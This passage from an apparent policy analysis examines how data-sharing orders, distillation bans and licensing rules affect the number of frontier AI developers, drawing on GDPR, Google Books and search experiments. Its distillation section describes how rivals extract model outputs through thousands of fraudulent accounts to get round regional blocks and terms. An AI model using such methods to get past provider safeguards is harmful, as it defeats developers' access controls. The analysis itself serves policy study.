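The July decision deals with some of the ways Google could degrade the data. It specifies the fields and requires daily batches. Google must also report each quarter how much each anonymisation step removes, and let companies test samples before they buy. The Commission can audit Google's costs itself. A price based on value would give Google more reason to cooperate, but estimates run into the billions, so it could also keep out every small company. Cost-based pricing with firm deadlines is probably better for newcomers, as long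 as the Commission is willing to enforce them.

### Who the thresholds leave out

The same commentary objects that the European thresholds will exclude technically excellent start-ups with little capital. Google wanted a higher minimum number of users. The Commission refused because the law gives access to "any" search engine, though it accepted that some genuine newcomers would have fewer than even 50,000 users. It suggests that recipients could use the data to improve the search results they supply to smaller companies. Those companies would then depend on another search engine instead of getting the data themselves.

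For frontier developers, the capital requirement hardly matters, because a company that can't raise €50 million can't train a frontier model either. The other requirements matter more. A developer needs 50,000 monthly users before it can get the data that would help it attract users. There also seems to be a gap between the two routes. A company founded three years ago that launched its search service last year is too old for the start-up route and hasn't offered search long enough for the other.

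Established chatbots easily meet the minimum number of users. OpenAI has reported 159.1 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU, more than 3,000 times the minimum. Some of the companies best placed to use the data are therefore already at the frontier. The court-ordered sharing is similar in that only rich rivals could afford it.

### What the orders can do for frontier training

Even without the ban on training, search queries would make a small training set. Google's old prices imply that its full quarterly dataset contained about 1.1 billion unique queries. If Google's filter had removed 95 per cent of the total, the Commission's method would leave roughly 19 billion. At five tokens each, they would total less than 100 billion tokens, or about 1 per cent of a ten-trillion-token training set. The data are valuable mainly because they show what users clicked, which helps a search system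 rank pages but teaches a language model little about medicine or programming.

The orders could still affect frontier developers through the product market. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), which supports the draft European measures, argues that sharing should ease the barriers created by Google's scale and its feedback from users. A chatbot that gives better answers about recent events can win more customers, and its developer can spend the revenue on chips and data for the next model.

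How much this helps a newcomer depends on how far behind it is. In the free-entry example, a newcomer whose product is worth 10 less to users than each of its three rivals' products would break even only if the shared data cut that disadvantage by three-quarters, to 2.5. Weak search is unlikely to account for that much of the gap between a new developer and the leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral already have models and customers, and the data could make it harder for Google to use its lead in search to pull ahead of them. That would help preserve the current number of frontier developers but is unlikely to increase it.

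A duty meant to bring new developers to the frontier would have to let recipients train models on the shared data, and probably have to cover richer material than search queries, such as records of people working with coding tools. This would make privacy harder to protect. A recipient can delete a search dataset after 13 months, but if a model has memorised part of it, the developer may have to retrain the model to remove that part.

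## Counting restrictions on training from other firms' models

A newcomer that cannot get a leading developer's data may still be able to buy answers from that developer's model and train on them, a practice called distillation. The leading developers forbid competitors from doing this. If the ban works, a newcomer has to spend more on chips, experts and experiments to reach the same level.

### How a weaker model learns from a stronger one

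The follower collects tasks, such as programming problems, and sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher. It discards the answers that fail a check and trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token. The most useful answers include the reasoning the teacher generated before its conclusion. In an older and stricter form of distillation, the student also learns the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that commercial models don't reveal those probabilities, so rivals can train only on the text.

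A model can learn a skill from a few thousand examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* reports a notable gain in reasoning from fewer than 920 examples. The model being trained has already learned most of its facts in pretraining, and the examples teach it to use those facts better, for instance by looking at a problem in several ways.

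Larger collections are cheap too. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. At the $10 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o text in 2024, that many tokens would cost $1 million. This is 0.3 per cent of what MiniMax spent in the first nine months of 2025, so the main obstacle to training on another firm's outputs is getting that firm's permission.

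*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) argues that distillation lowers the barrier to entry for start-ups and universities without large clusters of chips. In the free-entry example, three leaders each pay 100 to train a model, and followers can only build models worth 5 less to users. A follower would earn 64 from sales, so it stays out if training also costs it 100. If distillation cuts that cost to 33, two followers can enter, which raises the number of developers from three to five and lowers the HHI from 3,333 to about 2,130. The leaders still earn 136 each, which covers their training costs.

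If followers could make perfect copies of the leaders' models for 33, six of them would enter and every firm would earn 36. The leaders could no longer recover their investment of 100 and would stop training the models that followers copy. Whether a ban protects investment or only keeps competitors out therefore depends on how good the copies are.

### How much of the gap distillation closes

DeepSeek trained several smaller Qwen models on about 800,000 answers from its R1 model. Epoch AI compares these models' percentage scores on AIME (a hard school mathematics competition), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

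| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student kept about 90 per cent of its teacher's score on the two harder tests. The smallest kept 86 per cent of the teacher's score on MATH but only 36 per cent on AIME. Small models can evidently learn common problem types by imitation, but harder problems need a bigger model, which costs more to train and run.

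In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small Meta model on reasoning written by three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its score on school word problems rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. On MATH, a harder test, its score rose from 1 per cent to between 12 and 16 per cent, but training on questions and final answers alone raised it to 11 per cent. The commercial models' reasoning therefore added at most about 5 percentage points on MATH.

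Anthropic has tested how much worse a student model performs when trained only on summaries of the teacher's reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while a model trained on summaries solved 71.8 per cent. The second model failed 44 per cent more tasks but could still program well, so hiding the reasoning only partly protects the teacher.

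Distillation can also fail. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found tasks on which student models did worse after distillation and a stronger teacher did not consistently help. The best models also need reinforcement learning on their own attempts, as Interconnects stresses. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power used in reinforcement learning, and another model's answers cannot replace them. This helps explain why Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power.

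Leaders can also keep their best models private, which prevents followers from training on those models' outputs. But a model trained by distillation can overtake the model it learned from. Interconnects describes a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it well.

Observers disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says that frontier models' answers are a good starting point for reasoning training, but that losing them probably would not slow Chinese developers much. Interconnects says that the 150,000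 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February were too few to matter, but that the 13 million attributed to MiniMax could have noticeably improved the later stages of that company's training.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress, and other American developers protect their models equally well, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027. American chip controls have also become stricter, which will make the effect of distillation harder to isolate.

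### Terms, account blocks and the dispute of 2026

OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission. Such clauses worried American academics and builders of open models in 2022 and 2023, according to Interconnects, but nobody has taken action against the smaller ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation.

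Anthropic also refuses service in some regions, including China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this restriction and make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, OpenAI sent a House committee a memo making similar accusations against DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, as Mahmood told the committee in April. The White House then made a similar accusation, which Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

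On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies recommend that American developers watch for suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

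The advisory accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique but objects to its scale, its targets and the breach of companies' terms. It presents little evidence that outsiders can check, and some details are questionable. It says that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic didn't release those models until August and September 2025. Its list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and use for almost any purpose.

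China's government replied the next day. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). State media reported that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but had made no firm commitment. Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked about its researchers' use of GPT-4 to write training material.

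Congress has proposed several responses, none of which had become law by mid-November:

- **The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act** would publish a list of distillation attackers and open the way to sanctions. A House committee approved it without objection in the summer, and Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it on 15 November.
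- **The AI Cyber Defense Act** would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance against distillation from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that the agency would first have to separate attacks from ordinary sharing between open models.
- **The China FIREWALL Act** would ban federal agencies from using Chinese models, or software built on them.
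- **Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill** would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten Chinese companies, and also "derivative models" that others distil from them.

Zhou (2026) adds in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to the foreign companies on it.

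### Whether the law supports the ban

Copyright gives developers little protection against distillation. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt does not by itself make someone the author of what a model produces. In March 2025, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a copyrighted work needs a human author. OpenAI and Anthropic have also long assigned any rights they have in an answer to the customer who requested it. A developer that sued over distillation would therefore rely mainly on its contract.

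A contract binds only the parties to it. A company that opens an account with a developer agrees to its terms and breaks them if it trains a competing model on the answers, but a company that downloads answers someone else has published hasn't agreed to those terms. It might still be liable if it encouraged the account holder to break the contract, or bought the answers through a reseller acting on its behalf. Judge Alsup's dismissal of X's claims against Bright Data suggests another weakness, since he doubted that X could use its terms to control text it didn't own. A signed business contract would probably be easier to enforce than a website's terms.

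Fake accounts give developers stronger claims, based on fraud or unauthorised access. Trade-secret law might protect reasoning that a developer deliberately hides, but probably not answers it sells to any customer. A White House memorandum describes the existing computer-fraud and trade-secret statutes as inadequate against large-scale distillation, according to SUN MEDIA's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮* (2026). The same article reports that critics of the Model Theft Act mainly object that it relies too much on breaches of private terms, which companies can change at any time. They want the Act to apply only when deliberate account fraud is combined with systematic extraction, and to protect open-source work and safety research explicitly.

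Competition law could in principle limit the ban. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a software company's copyright because its standard licence forbade customers to write competing programs for 99 years. The ruling provides a defence only against copyright claims, so it wouldn't defeat a claim for breach of contract. An antitrust plaintiff would have to show that the developer has market power over access to frontier models. OpenAI's large share of chatbot use doesn't prove this, because a follower could train on outputs from Claude or Gemini instead.

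European law gives a follower a slightly better argument. Developers sell access to their models so that other businesses can build on them, which makes the models more like the platform in *Android Auto* than the delivery network in *Bronner*. But *Android Auto* concerned an app that would run on the platform, and a court may well treat copying the platform's abilities differently. The developer could also cite security to justify refusing.

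An agreement among the leading developers would be riskier for them than separate bans. Each may decide on its own whom to serve, but if they jointly refused to supply a competitor, that competitor could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Sharing intelligence about fraudulent accounts, as the agencies recommend, is easy to defend, but it would be much harder to justify exchanging lists of start-ups the companies considered competitive threats.

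### The charge of a double standard

Critics object that developers train on other people's work without permission and then forbid others to train on theirs. Johnson compares complaints about distillation with lawsuits in which authors, artists and media companies accuse the same American developers of using their work without payment. China's Commerce Ministry says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

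A developer can legally claim fair use for its own training while banning others from distilling its models, because fair use is a defence to copyright claims and the ban is a contract term. But websites have contract terms too, and Reddit's suit against Anthropic rests mainly on them. If courts enforce developers' terms strictly, they will find it harder to ignore publishers' terms. The combination of website restrictions and distillation bans is particularly bad for newcomers, because the leading developers used the open web before sites restricted it and now restrict the most convenient substitute, their models' outputs.

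Developers answer that copying a model's abilities differs from learning from text, because the copy can be dangerous. Anthropic says that companies have released distilled models without comparable safeguards, and that Zhipu distilled American models' cyber capabilities. It also fears that foreign militaries and intelligence services will use such models. The risk is real, but it comes from releasing a capable model without safeguards, whether or not it was distilled. The terms also forbid distillation by a follower whose safeguards are as good as those on the original model.

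Their other answer is that copying makes it harder for leaders to recover their investment. Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, fears that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind for 5 to 10 per cent of the cost. In the free-entry example, such copying would destroy the incentive to lead only if the copies were nearly perfect and arrived quickly. So far the leaders have kept investing, and Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when by its own account distillers were still active. Anthropic has also turned away paying distillers whose requests ran to trillions of tokens, so it evidently considers the threat serious enough to give up revenue.

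### Which developers a strict ban would hold back

A ban on distilling other firms' models would hurt the leading developers least, because they can distil their own. A follower inside a large technology group can use data from the group's other products. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* therefore predicts that a ban would hurt independent laboratories most, because they have the least good data. The advisory's accusation against Alibaba suggests that large groups also value distillation, though they could manage without it more easily than independent laboratories could.

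By contrast, a ban that companies can evade would handicap newcomers that obey it but not restrain their less scrupulous competitors. According to Interconnects, it is almost impossible to stop distillation through many scattered accounts. A start-up in California or Paris, with a reputation and assets to lose, is more likely to obey the terms than a company that already hides behind resellers.

Open-weight models give those newcomers a lawful alternative. A developer can run the teacher model on its own or rented chips, where no provider can block its access. It can also see the model's full reasoning and output probabilities, which allows the stricter form of distillation that isn't possible with commercial models. Licences differ on whether they permit distillation. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows it, while Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using the outputs to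 improve other language models. Meta relaxed that restriction with Llama 3.1.

This alternative causes a delay, since even the best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier in early December. A newcomer could probably close that gap if it had enough chips for its own reinforcement learning. Without those chips, it would not reach the frontier even if it could train on outputs from Claude or GPT.

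Two changes could lengthen the delay. First, an effective ban could weaken the open-weight models that law-abiding newcomers learn from. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and if that data mattered as much as they believe, a ban would have this effect. Second, under section 1651, an American start-up that distilled a Chinese model could not sell the result to the Defense Department. If it distilled Amazon's Ergo instead, it would start about six months behind. Reflection AI, an American start-up, released another possible teacher model, Beam, in October, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a proposal to promote such models.

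A strict ban would therefore probably not change the positions of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It would put more pressure on the wider group of eight or more developers, which includes Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models, according to Chen and Li. If Congress restricted those models while the leaders enforced their bans on training from their own models, a newcomer would have to rely on the few good American open-weight models or pay for the data and experiments itself.

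## Comparing the prediction with what earlier data and licensing rules did

The free-entry example predicts that a fixed charge for data leaves fewer firms in the market, and that a charge on newcomers alone does more harm than an equal charge on everyone. Most rules on AI training data are too new to test these predictions. But earlier rules changed who could use personal data, books, music and television broadcasts, and economists have measured how some of them affected the market.

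### Europe's privacy law and website suppliers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to limit the personal data they process and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue. Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and these vendors often receive data that identifies each visitor. A website can share liability for what its vendors do, so it can lower its legal risk by using fewer of them.

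Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, visited more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, recording every vendor that each home page contacted. They used a connection that made them appear to be in France. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average site had cut its vendors by 15 per cent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Concentration among vendors, measured by the HHI, rose by 17 per cent, from 146 to 171, because sites tended to keep the largest ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time.

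The HHI of 171 is low partly because it counts each Google product as a separate vendor. Google's products together had 28.8 per cent of links between sites and vendors before the law and 31.9 per cent a week later. If Google counts as one firm, the index rises by about 190 points, from under 900 to over 1,000. Without Google and Facebook, it would have fallen slightly.

By the end of 2018, both the number of vendors and the HHI had returned to roughly their earlier levels. But in advertising, which regulators had criticised most, sites still used 6 per cent fewer vendors and the market was still 6 per cent more concentrated. The recovery is hard to interpret because websites had been adding vendors for years and might have added more without the law. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have learned that they could safely bring vendors back.

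*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) studied the same market over a longer period and found a much smaller change.

| | Johnson and colleagues | Peukert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 27,303 | 110,706 |
| Period | May to December 2018 | May 2017 to November 2018 |
| Apparent location of the visitor | France | California |
| HHI before the law | 146, with Google's products counted separately | 951, with Google counted as one firm |
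| Change in HHI | +17% after one week, +1% after 27 weeks | +1.7%, allowing for earlier trends |

Google's overall share rose by only 0.3 percentage points in the second study, from 29.7 per cent. It gained 1.4 points in analytics, where vendors handle a lot of personal data, but lost 1.1 points in video. The effect was probably smaller partly because the visitor was in California, and websites had less reason to change what they showed to people there.

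Both studies found that fewer websites used Google after the law, even as its share rose. Facebook's reach also fell, from 49.8 to 45.0 per cent of the sites that Johnson and colleagues visited. A rule can therefore reduce the leading firms' business and still make the market more concentrated, if smaller firms lose more. Opposition from large AI developers doesn't by itself show that a data rule would help their competitors.

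The concentration came from websites choosing larger vendors, perhaps because they trusted those vendors more to comply. Some economists had expected it to come from users refusing consent to companies they had never heard of, but the HHI rose by 25 points both on sites with a consent tool and on sites without one. The free-entry example doesn't include customers who prefer larger suppliers, but AI could have them. A business worried about copyright claims over a model's training data might prefer a developer rich enough to cover the business's losses.

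Neither study had a clean comparison group, because the law covers any company that targets people in Europe. The timing is still good evidence that the law caused the initial drop, since three-quarters of it happened within days of the deadline. Peukert and colleagues also found no significant change on piracy sites, which have little reason to obey the law. But they found a drop among non-EU websites that served people outside the EU, so a European rule on training data could also change what developers do elsewhere.

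### How many apps the same law kept out

Mobile apps provide more direct evidence on market entry. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the entry rate of new apps fell by 47 per cent.

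The economists explain the two effects with a model much like the free-entry example. A developer launches an app if

expected revenue > cost of development

The law raised costs and lowered revenue, partly by restricting targeted advertising, so fewer planned apps were expected to earn more than they cost. Owners of existing apps already knew their revenue and only had to compare it with the cost of compliance. Apps that earned little therefore closed when the law took effect, while the prospect of the law could discourage new apps earlier.

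Developers' own accounts support this. In a survey of 650 German app developers, 85 per cent complained of administrative burdens and 48 per cent complained of additional costs. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey reached only developers that were still in business, so it may understate the burden.

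NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of successful new apps also fell by more than 40 per cent, so the missing apps were not all bad ones. Developers can't reliably predict which apps people will like, so a cost that stops half of all launches also stops many of the successes. Janßen and colleagues use a structural model to estimate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by 32 per cent. This estimate excludes the value of better privacy, and it depends on the model's assumptions far more than the count of apps does.

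In AI, too, it is hard to predict which start-ups will succeed. When Anthropic started in 2021, few people could have known that it would reach the frontier. A data rule that blocked half of the well-funded AI start-ups of that period could easily have blocked one of today's leaders, even if most of the others it blocked would have failed anyway.

### The Google Books settlement

The privacy studies concern a cost that every firm had to pay. In the Google Books case, the danger was that Google would get permission that its rivals couldn't obtain at any price. Google began scanning library books in 2004 without asking the copyright owners, and authors and publishers sued the following year. They reached a settlement with Google in 2008 and revised it in 2009.

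Under the revised terms, Google could scan books, sell access to them and place advertising beside them if it paid copyright owners 63 per cent of the revenue. It would also pay them at least $60 for each eligible book it had already scanned, a fiftieth of the rate in Anthropic's 2025 settlement. Google needed permission to display books still in print, but could display out-of-print books unless their owners objected. Its rights were non-exclusive, so owners could also license their books to its competitors.

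The Google Books settlement would have allowed Google to use books whose owners nobody could find, because a class-action settlement binds every member who doesn't opt out, including people who never hear of it. A competitor would have had nobody to ask for a licence. The revised settlement removed a clause entitling Google to the best future licence terms, according to WIPO's *The Amended Google Book Settlement*, but this didn't help rivals license those books.

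In March 2011, Judge Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc* (2011), partly because it would have rewarded Google's unauthorised copying with a significant advantage. The Regulatory Review's *Federal Judge Rejects Amended Google Books Settlement* (2011) quotes his warning of "a de facto monopoly over unclaimed" works and presents competition as an important ground for the decision. The Laboratorium's *Inside Judge Chin's Opinion* (2011) argues that the decision rested on a narrower point, that a class action over scanning and short extracts couldn't authorise a future business selling whole books. The Laboratorium's reading is more convincing, since the judge suggested that the parties could fix most of the problems by including only owners who opted in.

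The case is good evidence that a licence can be non-exclusive in its terms but exclusive in practice. Because the settlement never took effect, it provides no evidence of how such a licence affects a market. Anthropic's settlement with authors doesn't raise the same exclusivity problem, since it covers only past copying.

Rejecting the settlement also didn't take away Google's scans. The collection holds 40 million books and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Worried About AI Monopoly?* (Carrier and Slater, 2025). At 133,000 tokens each, 40 million books would contain about 5 trillion tokens, half of a ten-trillion-token training set. A newcomer that paid $20 to buy and scan each book would spend $800 million, or 16 per cent of a $5 billion annual budget. Google may not have the right to train on every scan, but a rule that forbids using pirated copies clearly costs Google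 less than it costs a company that has to start scanning now.

### Blanket licences for music

American music licensing shows how the law can give everyone access to works owned by millions of different people. ASCAP and BMI collectively license the public performance of songs for composers and publishers. Under a blanket licence, a radio station pays one fee to play anything in one body's catalogue. This avoids thousands of negotiations but makes each body a powerful seller. The Justice Department has restrained both through court-approved consent decrees since 1941.

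The decrees require ASCAP and BMI to license anyone who applies and to treat similar customers alike. If they can't agree on a fee with an applicant, a federal judge in New York sets one, and the applicant can play the music while it waits. ASCAP and BMI may take only non-exclusive rights from their members, so a broadcaster can still license music directly from a composer.

The internet radio company Pandora tested these protections. Several large publishers tried to withdraw only their digital rights from ASCAP so that they could charge digital services more. In 2013 a judge ruled that ASCAP had to keep licensing its whole catalogue to Pandora, and in 2014 she set the fee at 1.85 per cent of revenue. Without the decree, Pandora might have had to pay more than older broadcasters or lose the songs.

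The decrees fit the free-entry example, in which equal terms and sales-based fees harm newcomers least. But they have covered most American performance rights for more than eighty years, which leaves no good comparison group, so it is hard to tell how many broadcasters or streaming services would have failed without them.

The ASCAP and BMI licences also show the limits of a licence that covers only one input. They cover a song's composition but not its recording, and recordings cost Pandora many times as much. A streaming service that lets users pick songs has to negotiate with the major record companies, which don't have to treat newcomers like established services. A blanket licence for books and news would similarly leave an AI developer to negotiate for videos, posts and code.

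The comparison is weaker on how owners get paid. Radio stations can report which songs they played, and ASCAP and BMI divide the money accordingly. A developer can list the works in its training set, but no agreed method exists for measuring how much each one contributed to the model. This problem affects how well a licence rewards creators more than whether it keeps entry open.

### Cable television and video recorders

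Courts have sometimes helped newcomers by deciding that they needed no licence. American cable companies began by picking up broadcasters' signals and sending them to homes with poor reception. In 1968 and 1974 the Supreme Court held that this didn't infringe copyright. Carrier and Slater explain that the Court treated cable as a way of improving viewers' access to programmes they were already entitled to watch.

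Congress then replaced free use with a statutory licence in 1976. Cable companies could carry broadcasts without negotiating if they paid a fee based mainly on revenue, and the smallest systems paid very little. The fee also applied to companies that had grown while the signals were free, unlike a rule that exempts models already trained.

The film studios had less success against the video recorder. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold the manufacturer liable for users' copying, because the machine had substantial lawful uses. Carrier and Slater note that home video later earned the studios more than cinemas did. They use such cases to argue that limits on copyright protect new technologies from established industries, and that courts should treat AI training the same way.

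These examples were chosen to support an argument, though, and some newcomers have lost. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo, a start-up that sent broadcast television to subscribers over the internet, and the company went bankrupt within months. A video recorder also differs from an AI model in that its maker didn't copy films to build it.

The cable rulings let cable compete with broadcasters, but for decades most American towns had only one cable company, because laying a second network was expensive and local authorities often granted exclusive franchises. Free programmes let a new technology into the market without creating many firms that used it. The same could happen in AI if training data were free but only a few companies could afford the chips.

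### How much search data improves search results

Experiments with search engines test a different part of the argument, whether data from many users gives the leader an advantage that smaller rivals can't match. They are especially relevant to the feedback developers collect from chatbots and coding tools.

For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz ran 5,000 queries through the same algorithm while varying how much of its past click data the algorithm could use, from 0.1 per cent to all of it. Human assessors rated the results for 493 of the queries without knowing which search engine had produced them.

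Cliqz's results for popular queries stopped improving once it used about 20 per cent of its data, and were about as good as Google's. Its results for rare queries, which made up 74 per cent of searches, were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. The researchers conclude that sharing data is probably necessary but not sufficient for more competition in search. Cliqz closed shortly after the experiment.

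In *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2024) examined how losing access to a market leader's data affects a company. They studied an app in China that combined its own search suggestions with those from the country's leading search engine. For 108 days, the app randomly withheld the search engine's suggestions from some of its 2.3 million test users. Those users clicked on suggestions 4.6 per cent less often than the others.

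The loss shrank from 8–9 per cent in the first three weeks to about 4 per cent in the last few. The app seems to have improved its own suggestions as it collected more data from searches made without the leader's help. A short experiment would therefore have overstated the value of the leader's data by a factor of about two. The recovery also suggests that a company relying on shared data may learn less from its own users. But this app's search suggestions had about 100 million monthly users, and a start-up with few users would take much longer to replace what it had lost.

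Better search results don't necessarily win customers. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 American desktop users and paid some of them to try Microsoft's Bing. Of the Google users who switched for two weeks in return for $10, a third stayed with Bing when they could choose freely again. Many hadn't known they would like it. The economists estimate that Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 per cent if users paid attention, knew how good each search engine was and could switch without effort.

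Sharing Google's data would do almost nothing by comparison. Using Bing's search records, Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's click data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. In their model, Google's market share stays at 88.9 per cent because the improvement is small and users barely respond to it. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. When they made Bing's results worse, its share fell by 3.4 percentage points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a fall of about 9 points.

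The German and American results conflict less than they seem to. Cliqz had very little data, so each addition helped, while Bing already had enough to answer many rare queries. Klein and colleagues measured the quality of results, and Allcott and colleagues also estimated whether quality changes market shares. Together, the studies suggest that shared data most helps the smallest search engines, which also have the hardest time getting people to try them.

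The American figures also allow a rough check on the feedback loop in AI. If every search that doesn't lead to a click counts as an error, Google's data would reduce Bing's errors by 1.7 per cent, from 76.5 to 75.2 per cent of searches. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.1, nine times as much data would reduce errors by about 20 per cent. The check understates the benefit because many searches without a click aren't failures, but it still suggests that extra feedback on common requests quickly becomes less useful. Logs of long coding tasks may be more like rare queries, because each project differs and a developer sees few examples of any one problem.

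### What carries over to frontier AI

The best-supported part of the prediction is that fixed compliance costs reduce entry. Google's gains after the GDPR are also consistent with the prediction, though they show websites choosing a large vendor more than small vendors closing. The case for uniform licences rests on how music and cable licences work, because nobody has compared otherwise similar markets with and without them. For exclusive access, the evidence from Google Books is only a judge's forecast. The number of vendors had recovered by the end of 2018, which suggests that an initial rise in concentration may not be permanent.

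The app study is a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI because frontier developers spend so much on computing. A developer whose app earns $50,000 a year can't pay $100,000 for lawyers and a data protection officer. For an AI company spending $5 billion a year, the same bill would be 0.002 per cent of its costs. A data rule that cost this much to follow could close many small companies that build products on existing models without changing the number of frontier developers.

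In the free-entry example, training costs 90 and five firms can each pay a lump sum of up to 10 and stay in business, so a charge below 11 per cent of the training cost drives no firm out. For the newcomer spending $5 billion a year, news licences fall well below that level, but licensing ten trillion tokens at a tenth of a cent each would cost twice its budget. None of the privacy studies covers a charge close to that size, so they can't rule out a much bigger effect from a duty to license everything.

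High computing costs also make the hopeful cases a weaker guide to frontier AI. Pandora needed music more than it needed expensive equipment, so a guaranteed licence removed one of its main obstacles. A frontier developer is more like the cable companies, which got programmes free but still had to pay for their networks. A uniform data licence could keep a well-funded newcomer from losing to rivals with better licensing terms, but the newcomer would still have to pay for chips.

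The advantage of exclusive access depends less on the cost of chips, because a newcomer can't always make up for missing data by spending more. If the court had approved the Google Books settlement, even a rival with unlimited computing power would have had no owner to ask for permission to use an unclaimed book.

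## Assessing what fewer developers would mean for outside oversight

If a data rule left fewer frontier developers, outside overseers such as government testers, legislators and independent evaluators would have fewer companies to watch, but each company would be harder to replace.

### Cheaper inspection and stronger companies

Every developer has its own models, tests and records for an inspector to learn. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) counted more than 160 organisations that had released a general-purpose model by early 2025, 95 of them for the first time in 2023. Documentation got worse as releases sped up, and about two-fifths of new models came without even a parameter count. The paper concludes that the burden on overseers has grown. But most of these organisations are far from the frontier,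 so losing one frontier developer would barely reduce that burden.

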